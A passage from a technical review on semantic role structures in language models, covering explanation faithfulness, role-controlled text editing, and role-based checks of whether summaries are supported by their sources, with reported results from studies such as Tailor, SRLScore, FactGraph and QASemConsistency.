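To show that roles make predictions easier to explain, Youm and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, a separate language model, to explain REFLECT's outputs. REFLECT had predicted a politeness score of 3.49 for the request to send a link. Given only the sentence and the score, gpt-oss-120b cited the softening words *could* and *possibly* and the question form. Given the role labels and REFLECT's pattern for politeness as well, it described *you* as the agent and *me* as the recipient, and still mentioned both softening words.

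This shows that a language model mentions roles when its prompt includes them. It isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued depends on how the prediction was actually made. The prompt included neither the attention weights nor the gate, and the pattern from ARG0 to ARG2 is the same for every politeness example. If the gate had blocked the roles completely, gpt-oss-120b would have received the same information for the same score. The explanation without roles might even be more faithful, if REFLECT relied mainly on *could* and *possibly*.

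Youm and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call the comparison qualitative and illustrative, and leave tests that alter the input to future work. One such test could go as follows:

1. Record REFLECT's score for a sentence, along with an explanation that names the role that mattered most.
2. Keep the words the same but delete that role's label, or swap the labels ARG0 and ARG2, and run REFLECT again.
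3. Do the same with a role that the explanation doesn't mention, and with random changes to the labels.
4. Restore the labels and change a word such as *possibly*, while holding the role vector fixed.
5. Check over many sentences whether the explanations pick out the changes that affect the score most.

Suppose deleting the recipient's label lowers the score from 3.49 to 3.47, but deleting *possibly* in step 4 lowers it to 2.80. An explanation that attributes the score to the recipient would then be wrong.

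Researchers should collect the explanations before changing the labels, then judge them by how well they predict the effects on REFLECT's score. Checking whether the explanation changes with the labels isn't enough, because the explaining model reads the labels and will probably change its wording whether or not REFLECT's score changes. The random changes in step 3 also matter, because unusual labels might affect REFLECT regardless of what they mean.

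### When structure guarantees a faithful explanation

Some systems don't need such a test to show what information they used. Jin and colleagues describe a model with two stages, where *x* is the text, *r* is its structure and *y* is the answer:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *r*)

The second stage receives only the structure, not the text, so it must give the same answer for two sentences with the same structure, such as the nurse's sentence and its passive. Researchers call such a structure a bottleneck because all the information has to pass through it. The hospital program that fills in its records from role labels alone has this kind of bottleneck.

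The guarantee no longer holds if information from the text can reach the answer by another path, as it can in every system described so far in this section. SemBERT and SIFT keep the model's ordinary word vectors, and the prompts include the sentence as well as the graph. In REFLECT, *p* goes directly into the final sum. Even removing *p* would not create a bottleneck, because the role vectors are averages of BERT's hidden states. The hidden state at *me* can contain information about *possibly*, so a high weight on the recipient doesn't mean that the recipient itself was important.

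A true bottleneck shows that the answer came from the structure, but not how the second stage used it. If that stage is a neural network, it might still follow a bad rule, such as always choosing the last argument in the list. A bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. When Raut and colleagues gave Llama only the AMR graph of a SQuAD passage, its F1 was 48% with three worked examples, compared with 59% for the text. With five examples, the graph-only score fell to 26%. Fine-tuning might reduce this loss of accuracy, since Llama had no special training in AMR.

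### Proofs and the translation into logic

Replacing the second stage with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, also makes the reasoning visible. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* describes role structures as suitable for systematic translation into logical forms. The nurse's sentence could become:

∃*e* [Give(*e*) ∧ Giver(*e*, nurse) ∧ Receiver(*e*, doctor) ∧ Given(*e*, file)]

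In words, there was an event of giving in which the nurse was the giver, the doctor was the receiver and the file was the thing given. The prover also needs a general rule, that whoever receives something in an act of giving then has it:

∀*e*, *x*, *y* [Give(*e*) ∧ Receiver(*e*, *x*) ∧ Given(*e*, *y*) → Has(*x*, *y*)]

From these facts it can prove Has(doctor, file). The proof is a faithful explanation because it is the calculation that produced the answer. Anyone can check this by deleting facts. The proof fails without the receiver but still works without the giver, so any explanation in which the answer depends on the nurse is false.

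However, the prover can't check whether the logical form matches the sentence. If the translator misreads the passive *The doctor was given the file by the nurse* and makes the doctor the giver and the nurse the receiver, the prover will validly derive that the nurse has the file. The explanation is then faithful to the reasoning, even though the answer contradicts the sentence. Idioms cause the same problem. If the translator treats a swan song as a kind of bird song, the mistake will carry over into every proof that uses that translation. The general rules can also be wrong, because a person or a language model has to write them. The rule used here, for example, ignores the possibility that the doctor later gave the file to someone else.

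It also matters when the prover runs. Suppose a language model answers first and then writes an explanation, which a translator turns into logic for the prover to check. A valid proof would show that the translated explanation supports the answer, but the model could still have reached that answer by naming the last person mentioned.

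## Does role structure give finer control over what a model writes?

Role labels can also serve as instructions to a model. A user can specify who does what to whom and have the model write the sentence, or have it change one role in an existing sentence and leave the rest alone.

Suppose we want to edit a sentence so that the nurse gives the file to a porter instead of to the doctor. A successful edit changes the chosen role as requested, leaves everything else the same, and produces fluent text.

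| Result | Recipient changed? | Rest unchanged? | Fluent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nurse gave the porter the file.* | yes | yes | yes |
| *The nurse sent the porter a letter.* | yes | no | yes |
| *The porter gave the doctor the file.* | no | no | yes |
| *The nurse gave porter the the file.* | yes | yes | no |

It isn't always obvious what should count as unchanged. Replacing the doctor with the porter in *The nurse gave the doctor the file* could produce *The porter was given the file by the nurse*, which keeps the other roles but changes the wording. That is fine if only the meaning matters. Changing one role can also require changes elsewhere. In *The nurse gave the doctor the file he had asked for*, replacing *the doctor* with *the porters* means changing *he* to *they*.

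### Role codes in the input

The first systems of this kind used special codes. *InFillmore* (2021) lets users choose the FrameNet frame for a missing piece of text. One version does this by forcing the model to use a word that evokes the frame. *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items* (2022) tags each input word with its role, so a user can decide, for example, whether the dog or the cat is the agent.

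The most detailed system is the one that Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Tailor*. Its input starts with a list of codes based on PropBank. For a sentence about a doctor comforting an athlete in an operating room, the codes could be:

| Code | Instruction |
|---|---|
| VERB+active+past: comfort | use *comfort* in the active voice and past tense |
| AGENT+complete: the doctor | use exactly this phrase as the agent |
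| PATIENT+partial: athlete | use a phrase containing this word as the patient |
| LOCATIVE+sparse: * | make up any location |

The text to keep follows the codes, with numbered blanks where Tailor can write new text. To reverse the roles, a user swaps the contents of the AGENT and PATIENT codes, and Tailor should write that the athlete comforted the doctor. To change only the recipient in the nurse's sentence, a user would blank out *the doctor* and keep the other words.

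Tailor is a fine-tuned version of T5-base, a fairly small model that turns one text into another. Training only on correct examples was not enough, because a model can ignore the codes and write a likelier sentence. For example, it might write that a doctor in an operating room comforted an athlete, even when the codes specify the reverse. Ross and colleagues therefore added 541,000 examples whose codes contradict the sentence, and trained Tailor to give those sentences a low probability.

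The Tailor paper tested its system on 1,000 sentences with randomly changed codes. A separate role labeller checked each output against the codes. The paper measured closeness by comparing the phrases that should have changed with those that did. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Tailor | Without the contradictory examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 70.5 | 60.3 |
| Correct content | 64.5 | 45.1 |
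| Closeness (F1) | 64.3 | 58.5 |

The edits were about as fluent as the originals. GPT-2's prediction error on the edited text was 0.982 times its error on the original.

Tailor gets the role wrong 30% of the time, which is too often for fine control, but it can probably do better than this figure suggests. Some of the random codes were impossible to follow, and Ross and colleagues call the results a lower bound. The labeller is also imperfect. On 98 phrases, its labels had a correlation of only 0.49 with the researchers' manual checks.

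Tailor was more clearly useful for producing training data. Ross and colleagues used it to swap agents and patients in about 11,000 sentences, then added the results to the SNLI training set, increasing its size by 2%. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS, the test of sentence pairs with overlapping words, from 64.7 to 70.5%. An older method that swaps grammatical subjects and objects reached 67.5%. With Tailor's data, accuracy rose from 30.5 to 59.7% on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but fell from 99.0 to 81.3% on pairs where it does. RoBERTa had become less likely to predict that a sentence follows from another with the same words, even when it does.

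### Role labels in a prompt for GPT-4

Cui and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Annotating FrameNet via Structure-Conditioned Language Generation*, tested whether role labels help a much larger model. They replaced the verb in FrameNet sentences with another from the same frame, such as *reward* for *discipline*. Some of the other phrases then no longer made sense. For example, people aren't usually rewarded for breaking rules. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite those phrases without changing their roles.

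A classifier judged whether the new phrases had the right roles, and a person, usually the first author, judged whether the sentences were acceptable. Cui and Swayamdipta then removed every sentence in which the classifier found a wrong role. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Labels in the prompt | Correct role | Acceptable | Acceptable after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 52.8 | 72.3 |
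| Role | 84.1 | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| Frame and role | 85.3 | 73.3 | 82.1 |

Labels clearly helped, but the prompt without them didn't specify which role to fill, so a plain description, such as "the reason for the reward", might have worked just as well. Filtering helped about as much as labelling. With no labels in the prompt, 72.3% of the sentences that passed the filter were acceptable, compared with 73.3% of unfiltered sentences written with both labels. The filter discarded about 28% of the sentences written without labels.

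### Roles as regions in a latent space

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* changes a vector that represents the whole sentence, rather than changing the prompt. The thesis uses variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a sentence *x* into a vector *z* and a decoder is trained to rebuild the sentence from *z*. The possible values of *z* form the latent space. Much of the work builds on Optimus, which uses BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder.

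One version also receives the sentence's sequence of role labels, *r*. Its training minimises this loss:

loss = −E[log *p*(*x* | *z*, *r*)] + β Σ max(λ, KLᵢ)

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the sentence badly. In the second, KLᵢ measures how far the encoder's distribution for the *i*th number in *z* is from the distribution expected from the roles alone. Keeping this distance small makes the space smoother, so nearby vectors tend to give similar sentences. But if it fell to zero, *z* would contain no information about the particular words. The loss does not fall further once KLᵢ drops below the threshold λ, and training repeatedly raises the weight β from 0 to 1.

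The thesis describes each combination of a word and a role, such as *animals* as ARG0, as a region called a convex cone. Adding two vectors from a cone always gives another vector in the same cone. Suppose the cone for *animals* as ARG0 contains every pair of positive numbers in which the first is at least twice the second. It then contains (5, 1), (6, 2) and their sum, (11, 3), but not their difference, (−1, −1). If a sentence's vector lies in the cones for all its word-role combinations, adding two sentence vectors should preserve the combinations they share, but subtracting one from the other may not.

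The results only partly fit this account. Adding the vectors for *animals require food for survival* and *animals require warmth for survival*, then sampling nearby vectors, gave four sentences. All kept *animals* as the agent, but only *animals require shelter to survive* also kept the shared verb and purpose. The others included *animals eat plants* and *animals produce milk*. Across the corpus, addition preserved shared pairs better than subtraction did, but it kept some of them less than half the time.

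To change a chosen feature, the thesis trains a decision tree to distinguish, for example, sentences with the verb *cause* from those with *mean*. The tree's branches show which numbers in *z* to change and by how much. In 71 of 100 attempts, the new sentence contained *mean*. This result covers only the first condition for a successful edit. While changing *fire causes chemical change* into a sentence with *means*, the model also produced *waste means igneous metal*. Another edit turned *water is a kind of substance* into *absorbing something is a kind of process*.

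### Pulling the regions apart

One reason for these side effects is that the regions overlap. The thesis therefore adds an invertible neural network, which maps each sentence vector to a new space and can map it back. The autoencoder, again built from BERT and GPT-2, stays frozen. If *T* is the mapping, *s* the sentence vector and μ the centre of its role-content cluster, training in effect maximises:

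−|*T*(*s*) − μ|² ÷ (1 − σ²) + log |det *T*′(*s*)|

The first term pulls each sentence towards its cluster's centre, and the second keeps the mapping from collapsing everything to a single point. Setting σ² to 0.6 makes the clusters tighter than a standard Gaussian, which has a variance of 1.

The clusters were already fairly distinct before this training. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the word in the ARG0 role with 97.2% accuracy in Optimus and 97.9% after the training. For verbs, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.2%. Some other classifiers improved by about four points.

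The effect is easier to see in interpolation, which moves in small steps from one sentence's vector to another's:

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*)*z*₁ + *t z*₂

The sentences *humans require freshwater for survival* and *animals require food to survive* both use the verb *require*, so every intermediate sentence between them should keep it. All of them did with the trained mapping, whereas Optimus produced intermediate sentences such as *humans eat plants for food*.

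The thesis also measures smoothness, the distance in meaning between the two end sentences divided by the total distance covered by the steps. If the end sentences are 3 units apart and the steps add up to 10, the smoothness is 0.3.

| Model | Average smoothness |
|---|---|
| Optimus | 0.220 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.259 |
| Invertible network without role labels | 0.251 |
| Invertible network with role labels | 0.282 |

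The role labels did help, but more than half of the advantage over Optimus was already there in the plain autoencoder.

### What the bottleneck loses

Editing a sentence in a latent space depends on whether the decoder can rebuild the parts that should stay the same. Optimus sometimes fails to do this even without an edit. Given *a bee is a kind of living thing*, it returned *a frog is a kind of amphibian*, which has the same grammatical pattern but different content.

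The thesis reduces this loss with T5VQVAE, which represents each token in a sentence with a vector chosen from a learned list of 10,000. Its reconstructions scored 0.82 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, while the best version of Optimus in the same test scored 0.68. T5VQVAE's interpolations were also much smoother, at 0.65 against 0.22, although it interpolates token by token and Optimus interpolates whole sentences.

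But this precision comes from controlling words, and it is less clear that it involves roles. In the printed example, *an animal requires warmth in cold environments*, changing the first vector alters the article, the second the noun and the third the verb. The vectors appear to follow word order, so the same position would have a different role in a passive sentence. In another example from the thesis, replacing the vector for *fish* in *a fish is a kind of aquatic animal* with the one for *shark* gives the expected sentence, but a text editor's find-and-replace would give the same result.

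The evidence for control over sentences comes mostly from short, regular statements about science, and the baselines are other autoencoders. The thesis doesn't compare these edits with those of a large language model asked in English to make them.

### Compared with a plain request

A current assistant could probably change the nurse's recipient if asked, so explicit roles have to offer something that a plain request doesn't. No research from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two directly, but several studies compare prompting with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it writes.

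Prompting usually does better than steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level, but fell further behind as the targets became more specific. This is discouraging for role control, which is very specific. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also notes that prompting remains competitive, and is sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account.

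Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a possible reason in *Steer Like the LLM*. A prompt strongly affects the hidden states of some tokens and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. When they trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, it compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. An edit to one role might need the same selectivity, since it should affect *doctor* but not *nurse*. Roles may also be harder to steer than style if they have less influence than syntax on a model's representation of a sentence, as *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* found.

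*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) comes closest to testing role control, though it steers verb tense and aspect. It counts an edit as effective only if the text has the intended feature and hasn't degenerated, and it also measures the effect on fluency. Kobrosly's edits to relation frames changed a model's answer about a grid, not the wording of a sentence.

None of the systems described here guarantees a correct edit. A simple program that replaced only the phrase labelled ARG2 would keep every other word the same, but it would leave *he* in place after changing *the doctor* to *the porters*, and it would replace the wrong phrase whenever the labeller made a mistake.

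The stronger case for explicit roles is that they make an edit measurable. A program can label the sentence before and after, then check that the recipient changed and the giver and the file did not. This works whether the new sentence came from Tailor, a latent space or a plain request, so the model that writes it needs no role structure of its own. But even a good labeller often gets at least one of a verb's arguments wrong, so many correct edits would fail the check. Someone who wants thousands of training sentences can discard those edits, as Cui and Swayamdipta did, but it is better to check a single edited sentence by reading it.

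## Does comparing predicate-argument structures catch statements the source does not support?

To check whether a summary names the right giver, an editor can have a program extract the roles from the source and the summary, then compare them. She doesn't need to know how the model wrote the summary. The extracted structure describes the two texts, not the model, so the check assesses only source faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything the summary says.

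### Comparing role tuples

Fan, Aumiller and Gertz (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, built a checker called SRLScore. It works in four steps:

1. Label the semantic roles in every sentence of the source and the summary.
2. For each verb, fill in a tuple (an ordered list) with seven slots: agent, negation, relation (the verb itself), patient, recipient, time and location.
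3. Compare each summary tuple with every source tuple, slot by slot, and keep the best score.
4. Average the best scores over all the summary's tuples.

The score for a summary tuple *s* and a source tuple *r* is:

score(*s*, *r*) = Σ *wᵢ* sim(*sᵢ*, *rᵢ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of slot *i* (1/7 by default), and sim measures how similar the two entries are. Both sums cover only the slots that the summary fills, so leaving out a date does not lower the score. Without the division, a correct tuple with four filled slots would score only 4/7.

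Suppose the source is *The nurse gave the doctor the file* and the summary is *The doctor gave the nurse the file*. The verb and the patient (the file) match, but the agent and the recipient are swapped. With exact matching, the summary scores 2/4, or 0.5. Its score on ROUGE-1, a common measure of shared words, is a perfect 1.

The table also includes a correct summary in the passive voice. The exact-matching column is for a program that first reduces *gave* and *given* to *give* and drops *the* and *by*. The last column shows the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source's entry, with both entries left unchanged.

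| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Tuples, exact matching | Tuples, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The doctor gave the nurse the file* (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *The doctor was given the file by the nurse* (correct) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Exact matching ranks the summaries correctly, but word overlap doesn't. *The doctor* gets half credit for matching *the nurse* because both contain *the*, while *given* gets none for matching *gave*. Fan and colleagues tried exact matching, word overlap and word vectors, and the tuples they print include articles such as *the*. Comparing roles can catch a reversal that counting shared words misses, but only if the program also has a sensible way to compare what fills each role.

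Labelling errors are another problem. At the earlier rough figure of 0.87 per argument, a program would label all three arguments correctly in both the source and the summary only about 43% of the time (0.87⁶). The true figure is probably higher, and the two structures may still match if the program makes the same mistake in both texts.

### Agreement with human ratings

Fan and colleagues compared SRLScore with human ratings of news summaries. The table shows Pearson correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, and each row shows one version of a metric. BARTScore and CoCo both use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

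| Metric | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| CoCo | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SRLScore | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| SRLScore with coreference | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

SRLScore did about as well as the other specialised metrics of its time, with no statistically significant differences between them. Its figures use whichever way of comparing entries worked best on each dataset. SRLScore took 2.35 seconds per summary, compared with 0.23 for BARTScore, and 19.32 seconds when it also linked phrases that refer to the same person.

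All the metrics did poorly on XSum, whose summaries paraphrase heavily. One source says the head of an advertising group is to step down, and the summary says the chief executive will resign. Human raters gave this summary 1, but SRLScore gave it 0.10. Verbs that describe an event from opposite sides, such as "buy" and "sell", are even harder. If the source says Chuck bought a car from Jerry and the summary says Jerry sold a car to Chuck, only the car matches under PropBank's labels. With exact matching, this correct summary would score 0.25, lower than the reversal of the nurse and the doctor. FrameNet's labels would avoid the role mismatch.

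Averaging can hide a single error. When a summary changed a retiring cricketer's name from Chris Tremlett to James Tremlett, human raters gave the summary 0, but SRLScore gave it 0.87 because almost everything else matched the source. Fan and colleagues suggest giving a single error more weight, though this would require a more accurate labeller.

### Graphs in the checker and in its training

An AMR graph covers a whole sentence, so it can include connections that a tuple for one verb leaves out. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the source says that Donald Trump has considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary says that he will fire him. The summary's graph lacks the node for *consider*.

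The overlap between the graphs correlated only weakly with human judgements (0.07 to 0.13), no better than a ROUGE measure (0.13). FactGraph therefore gives both the graphs and the text to a neural classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained on human judgements. The table compares it with FactCC+, a text-based classifier trained on the same judgements and on artificial errors. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported summaries and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

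| Balanced accuracy (%) | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC+ | 68.0 | 58.3 | 83.9 |
| FactGraph | 76.0 | 69.9 | 87.6 |

The combined scores are higher than either separate score, probably because errors are much more common in one collection than in the other. A classifier can then score well on the combined data partly by recognising which collection a summary comes from. The separate scores better measure how well it detects errors.

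FactGraph differs from FactCC+ in more than its use of graphs, so removing parts of FactGraph gives a fairer test of the graphs. On 300 development examples, balanced accuracy was 77.7% with only the graphs, 88.4% with only the text and 91.2% with both. Replacing the AMR graphs with graphs of grammatical links gave 90.2%. Most of the 2.8-point gain from adding graphs to the text therefore didn't require semantic roles, and the remaining point represents only a few examples.

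In *AMRFact*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) used AMR only to create training data. They turned correct summary sentences into graphs, introduced errors such as swapping the agent and the patient, and turned the graphs back into sentences. They trained RoBERTa to distinguish the correct sentences from the altered ones. The trained checker reads ordinary text, so it doesn't need a parser, but it doesn't show which role is wrong.

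AMRFact's balanced accuracy averaged 68.2% over two test sets, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Each did better on one set, and the differences were within the margins of error. Much of AMRFact's accuracy came from discarding unsuitable training examples, since it scored 61.1% without this filter. The same filter raised the score of a model trained on simpler, rule-based errors from 57.4% to 65.8%, so with filtering, the AMR-based errors had an advantage of only 2.4 points.

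### One question for each argument

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) presents QASemConsistency, a method that keeps predicate-argument structure explicit by turning each argument into a QA-SRL question and answer. A person or a model then judges whether the source supports each pair, and the overall score is the share of supported pairs.

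In one example, the source says a man with measles has died, but doctors don't yet know whether measles killed him. The summary says he died of measles. QASemConsistency separates *Who died? A man*, which the source supports, from *How someone died? From measles*, which it doesn't. FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, has a language model break the text into short statements. It produced *The man died of measles*, which combines the supported claim with the unsupported one.

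For 27% of the predicates that Cattan and colleagues examined, the source supported some of the question-answer pairs but not others. The annotators, who worked in groups of three, agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for news summaries, about 0.78 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from search engines. It was 0.35 in an earlier study that asked people to mark unsupported words in news summaries from the same collection.

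The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because its annotators received training and feedback. They also first identified phrases that the source didn't mention, and every pair with such a phrase as its answer automatically counted as unsupported, so one judgement could settle several pairs. But the newer method's scores also correlated better with people's overall preferences. The correlation was 0.73 across 37 pairs of summaries, compared with 0.11 for scores based on marked words. Results for biographies were inconclusive because there were only 16 pairs.

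Automating the method reduces its accuracy. The parser that writes the questions had an F1 of 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns, even with lenient matching of phrases. GPT-4o then judged the pairs with a balanced accuracy of 75.7% for news summaries, 79.2% for search answers and 82.4% for biographies. A language model judges whether *resign* means the same as *step down*, so this approach can handle paraphrases that SRLScore cannot.

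Splitting an event into separate questions can also hide an error. Suppose that in the source, the nurse gave the doctor the file and the porter gave the patient a letter, but in the summary, the nurse gave the patient the file. The source supports all three answers separately: the nurse gave something, someone gave the file, and someone gave something to the patient. But the summary is false because these facts come from two different events. SRLScore would find no single source tuple that matches. Human annotators would probably notice the error too, since they see the summary and all the questions about a verb together. The automatic entailment models that Cattan and colleagues tested were given only one question-answer pair at a time, alongside the source.

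### Small statements without a parser

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied a similar analysis to ordinary statements. They drew on neo-Davidsonian semantics, which treats a sentence as an event with one small statement for each participant or circumstance. They split 21 sentences this way by hand, then asked a language model to split other sentences, giving it eight of these examples at a time.

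They tested the method on biographies written by 12 language models. For each biography, they counted how many of the resulting statements were supported by the original sentences.

| Way of splitting the text | Supported statements per biography |
|---|---|
| Neo-Davidsonian examples in the prompt | 42.3 |
| FActScore's prompt | about 32 |
| Predicates and arguments from a grammatical parser | 29.2 |
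| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.0 |

A higher count isn't always better, because repeating the same fact in different ways would also raise it. Wanner and colleagues compared the methods' outputs in detail for only two sentences. In both, their method separated facts that the others combined. The original sentences didn't support 14% of the parser-based method's statements. For example, that method produced *The bachelor possessed a master's degree* from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees.

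The way a checker splits the text also affects the score. The same biographies received different FActScore results when split with different methods, so a low score may partly reflect bad splitting rather than errors in the biography.

Recent work suggests that language models can now split text fairly reliably without a separate parser. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages about veterinary medicine, and its manual check found no invented or missing claims. *TriQua* (2026) found that a method using strict three-part statements did well on biographies but much worse on texts with abstract ideas and complex objects. Linguistic analysis is still useful as a standard. *CLATTER* (2025), for example, used neo-Davidsonian splitting as an approximate benchmark for how finely a text can be divided.

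### Judging claims separately or all at once

A language model judge could also read the whole summary without splitting it. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but increased time and cost by a factor of two to four.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches using newer models. Each judge had to decide whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or didn't support an answer. In each test, half the answers were exact copies of the reference. The other half were common misconceptions in the first test and incomplete answers in the second. The judge was supposed to label the incomplete answers partly supported. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

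| Judge | Misconceptions: whole answer | Misconceptions: separate claims | Incomplete answers: whole answer | Incomplete answers: separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 56.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Judging claims separately worked slightly better for misconceptions, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Sonnet. It worked much worse for incomplete answers, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. The misconception test is more relevant here, because an incomplete answer can still be faithful to its source.

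Splitting a claim into smaller claims helps most when the checker has the right evidence for each one. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about six points on a dataset with separate evidence for each smaller claim. It made almost no difference when each smaller claim was paired with the evidence for the whole claim. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) shows that when a claim was not split enough, the checker sometimes accepted it even though the evidence supported only some of its parts.

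Results conflict on whether splitting claims about numbers into smaller questions helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a large benefit, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy because some of the questions led the model away from the main point. The 2025 system already considered several lines of reasoning, which may have made splitting unnecessary.

These studies test whether smaller claims help, but they don't test whether semantic roles are the best way to make them. The most direct comparison is still between AMRFact and GPT-4 Turbo, which nearly tied, and current language models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

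### Errors outside the roles

Some errors don't change any of the roles in a tuple. Replacing *may have given* with *gave* doesn't affect SRLScore, which has no slot for *may*. SRLScore does have a slot for negation, but its formula ignores slots that the summary leaves empty. If the source says that the nurse did not give the doctor the file and the summary drops *not*, the summary can still score 1. SRLScore treats a number as part of the phrase it appears in, so *four files* gets half credit against *three files* when phrases are compared by shared words.

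QASemConsistency relies on a judge instead of a fixed formula, but it also has gaps. It doesn't separate adjectives from nouns, so if a summary calls John's red car blue, the method can only mark the whole phrase *John's blue car* as wrong. It also ignores implied links between events. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, two sentences mention that John missed a train and that he was late, but in opposite orders. The order suggests which event caused the other, yet both sentences produce the same questions and answers.

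When Qiu and colleagues removed examples with errors about the time order and causes of events from AMRFact's training data, its average score fell from 68.2% to 63.4%. This was the largest drop for any type of error, even though these examples made up less than 4% of the training data. Removing examples with wrong participants, including swaps of agent and patient, lowered the score only to 66.5%.

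### Finding the wrong phrase

A role-based check can show an editor which parts of a summary to examine. The error in the cricketer's summary isn't apparent from its SRLScore of 0.87, but the two tuples show that the agents have different names. A list of mismatched roles would be more useful to the editor than the average score, though she would still have to dismiss false alarms such as a mismatch between *resign* and *step down*.

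A 2025 competition tested how well programs could locate false passages in language models' answers. In *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025) divided each answer into PropBank roles and checked the phrases against background text from GPT-4. In English, the overlap between the passages they marked and the passages they should have marked was 0.358, where 1 is a perfect match. Their best result in Arabic was 0.28. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system with the best average rank across languages, which retrieved relevant text, identified false content and then matched it to the wording of the answer.

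The role-based system may have lost much of the benefit of its labels. In one published example, it checks the phrase *in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China* without the verb. A system that checked *The doctor gave the nurse the file* this way would find both people in the source but could miss that their roles had been swapped.
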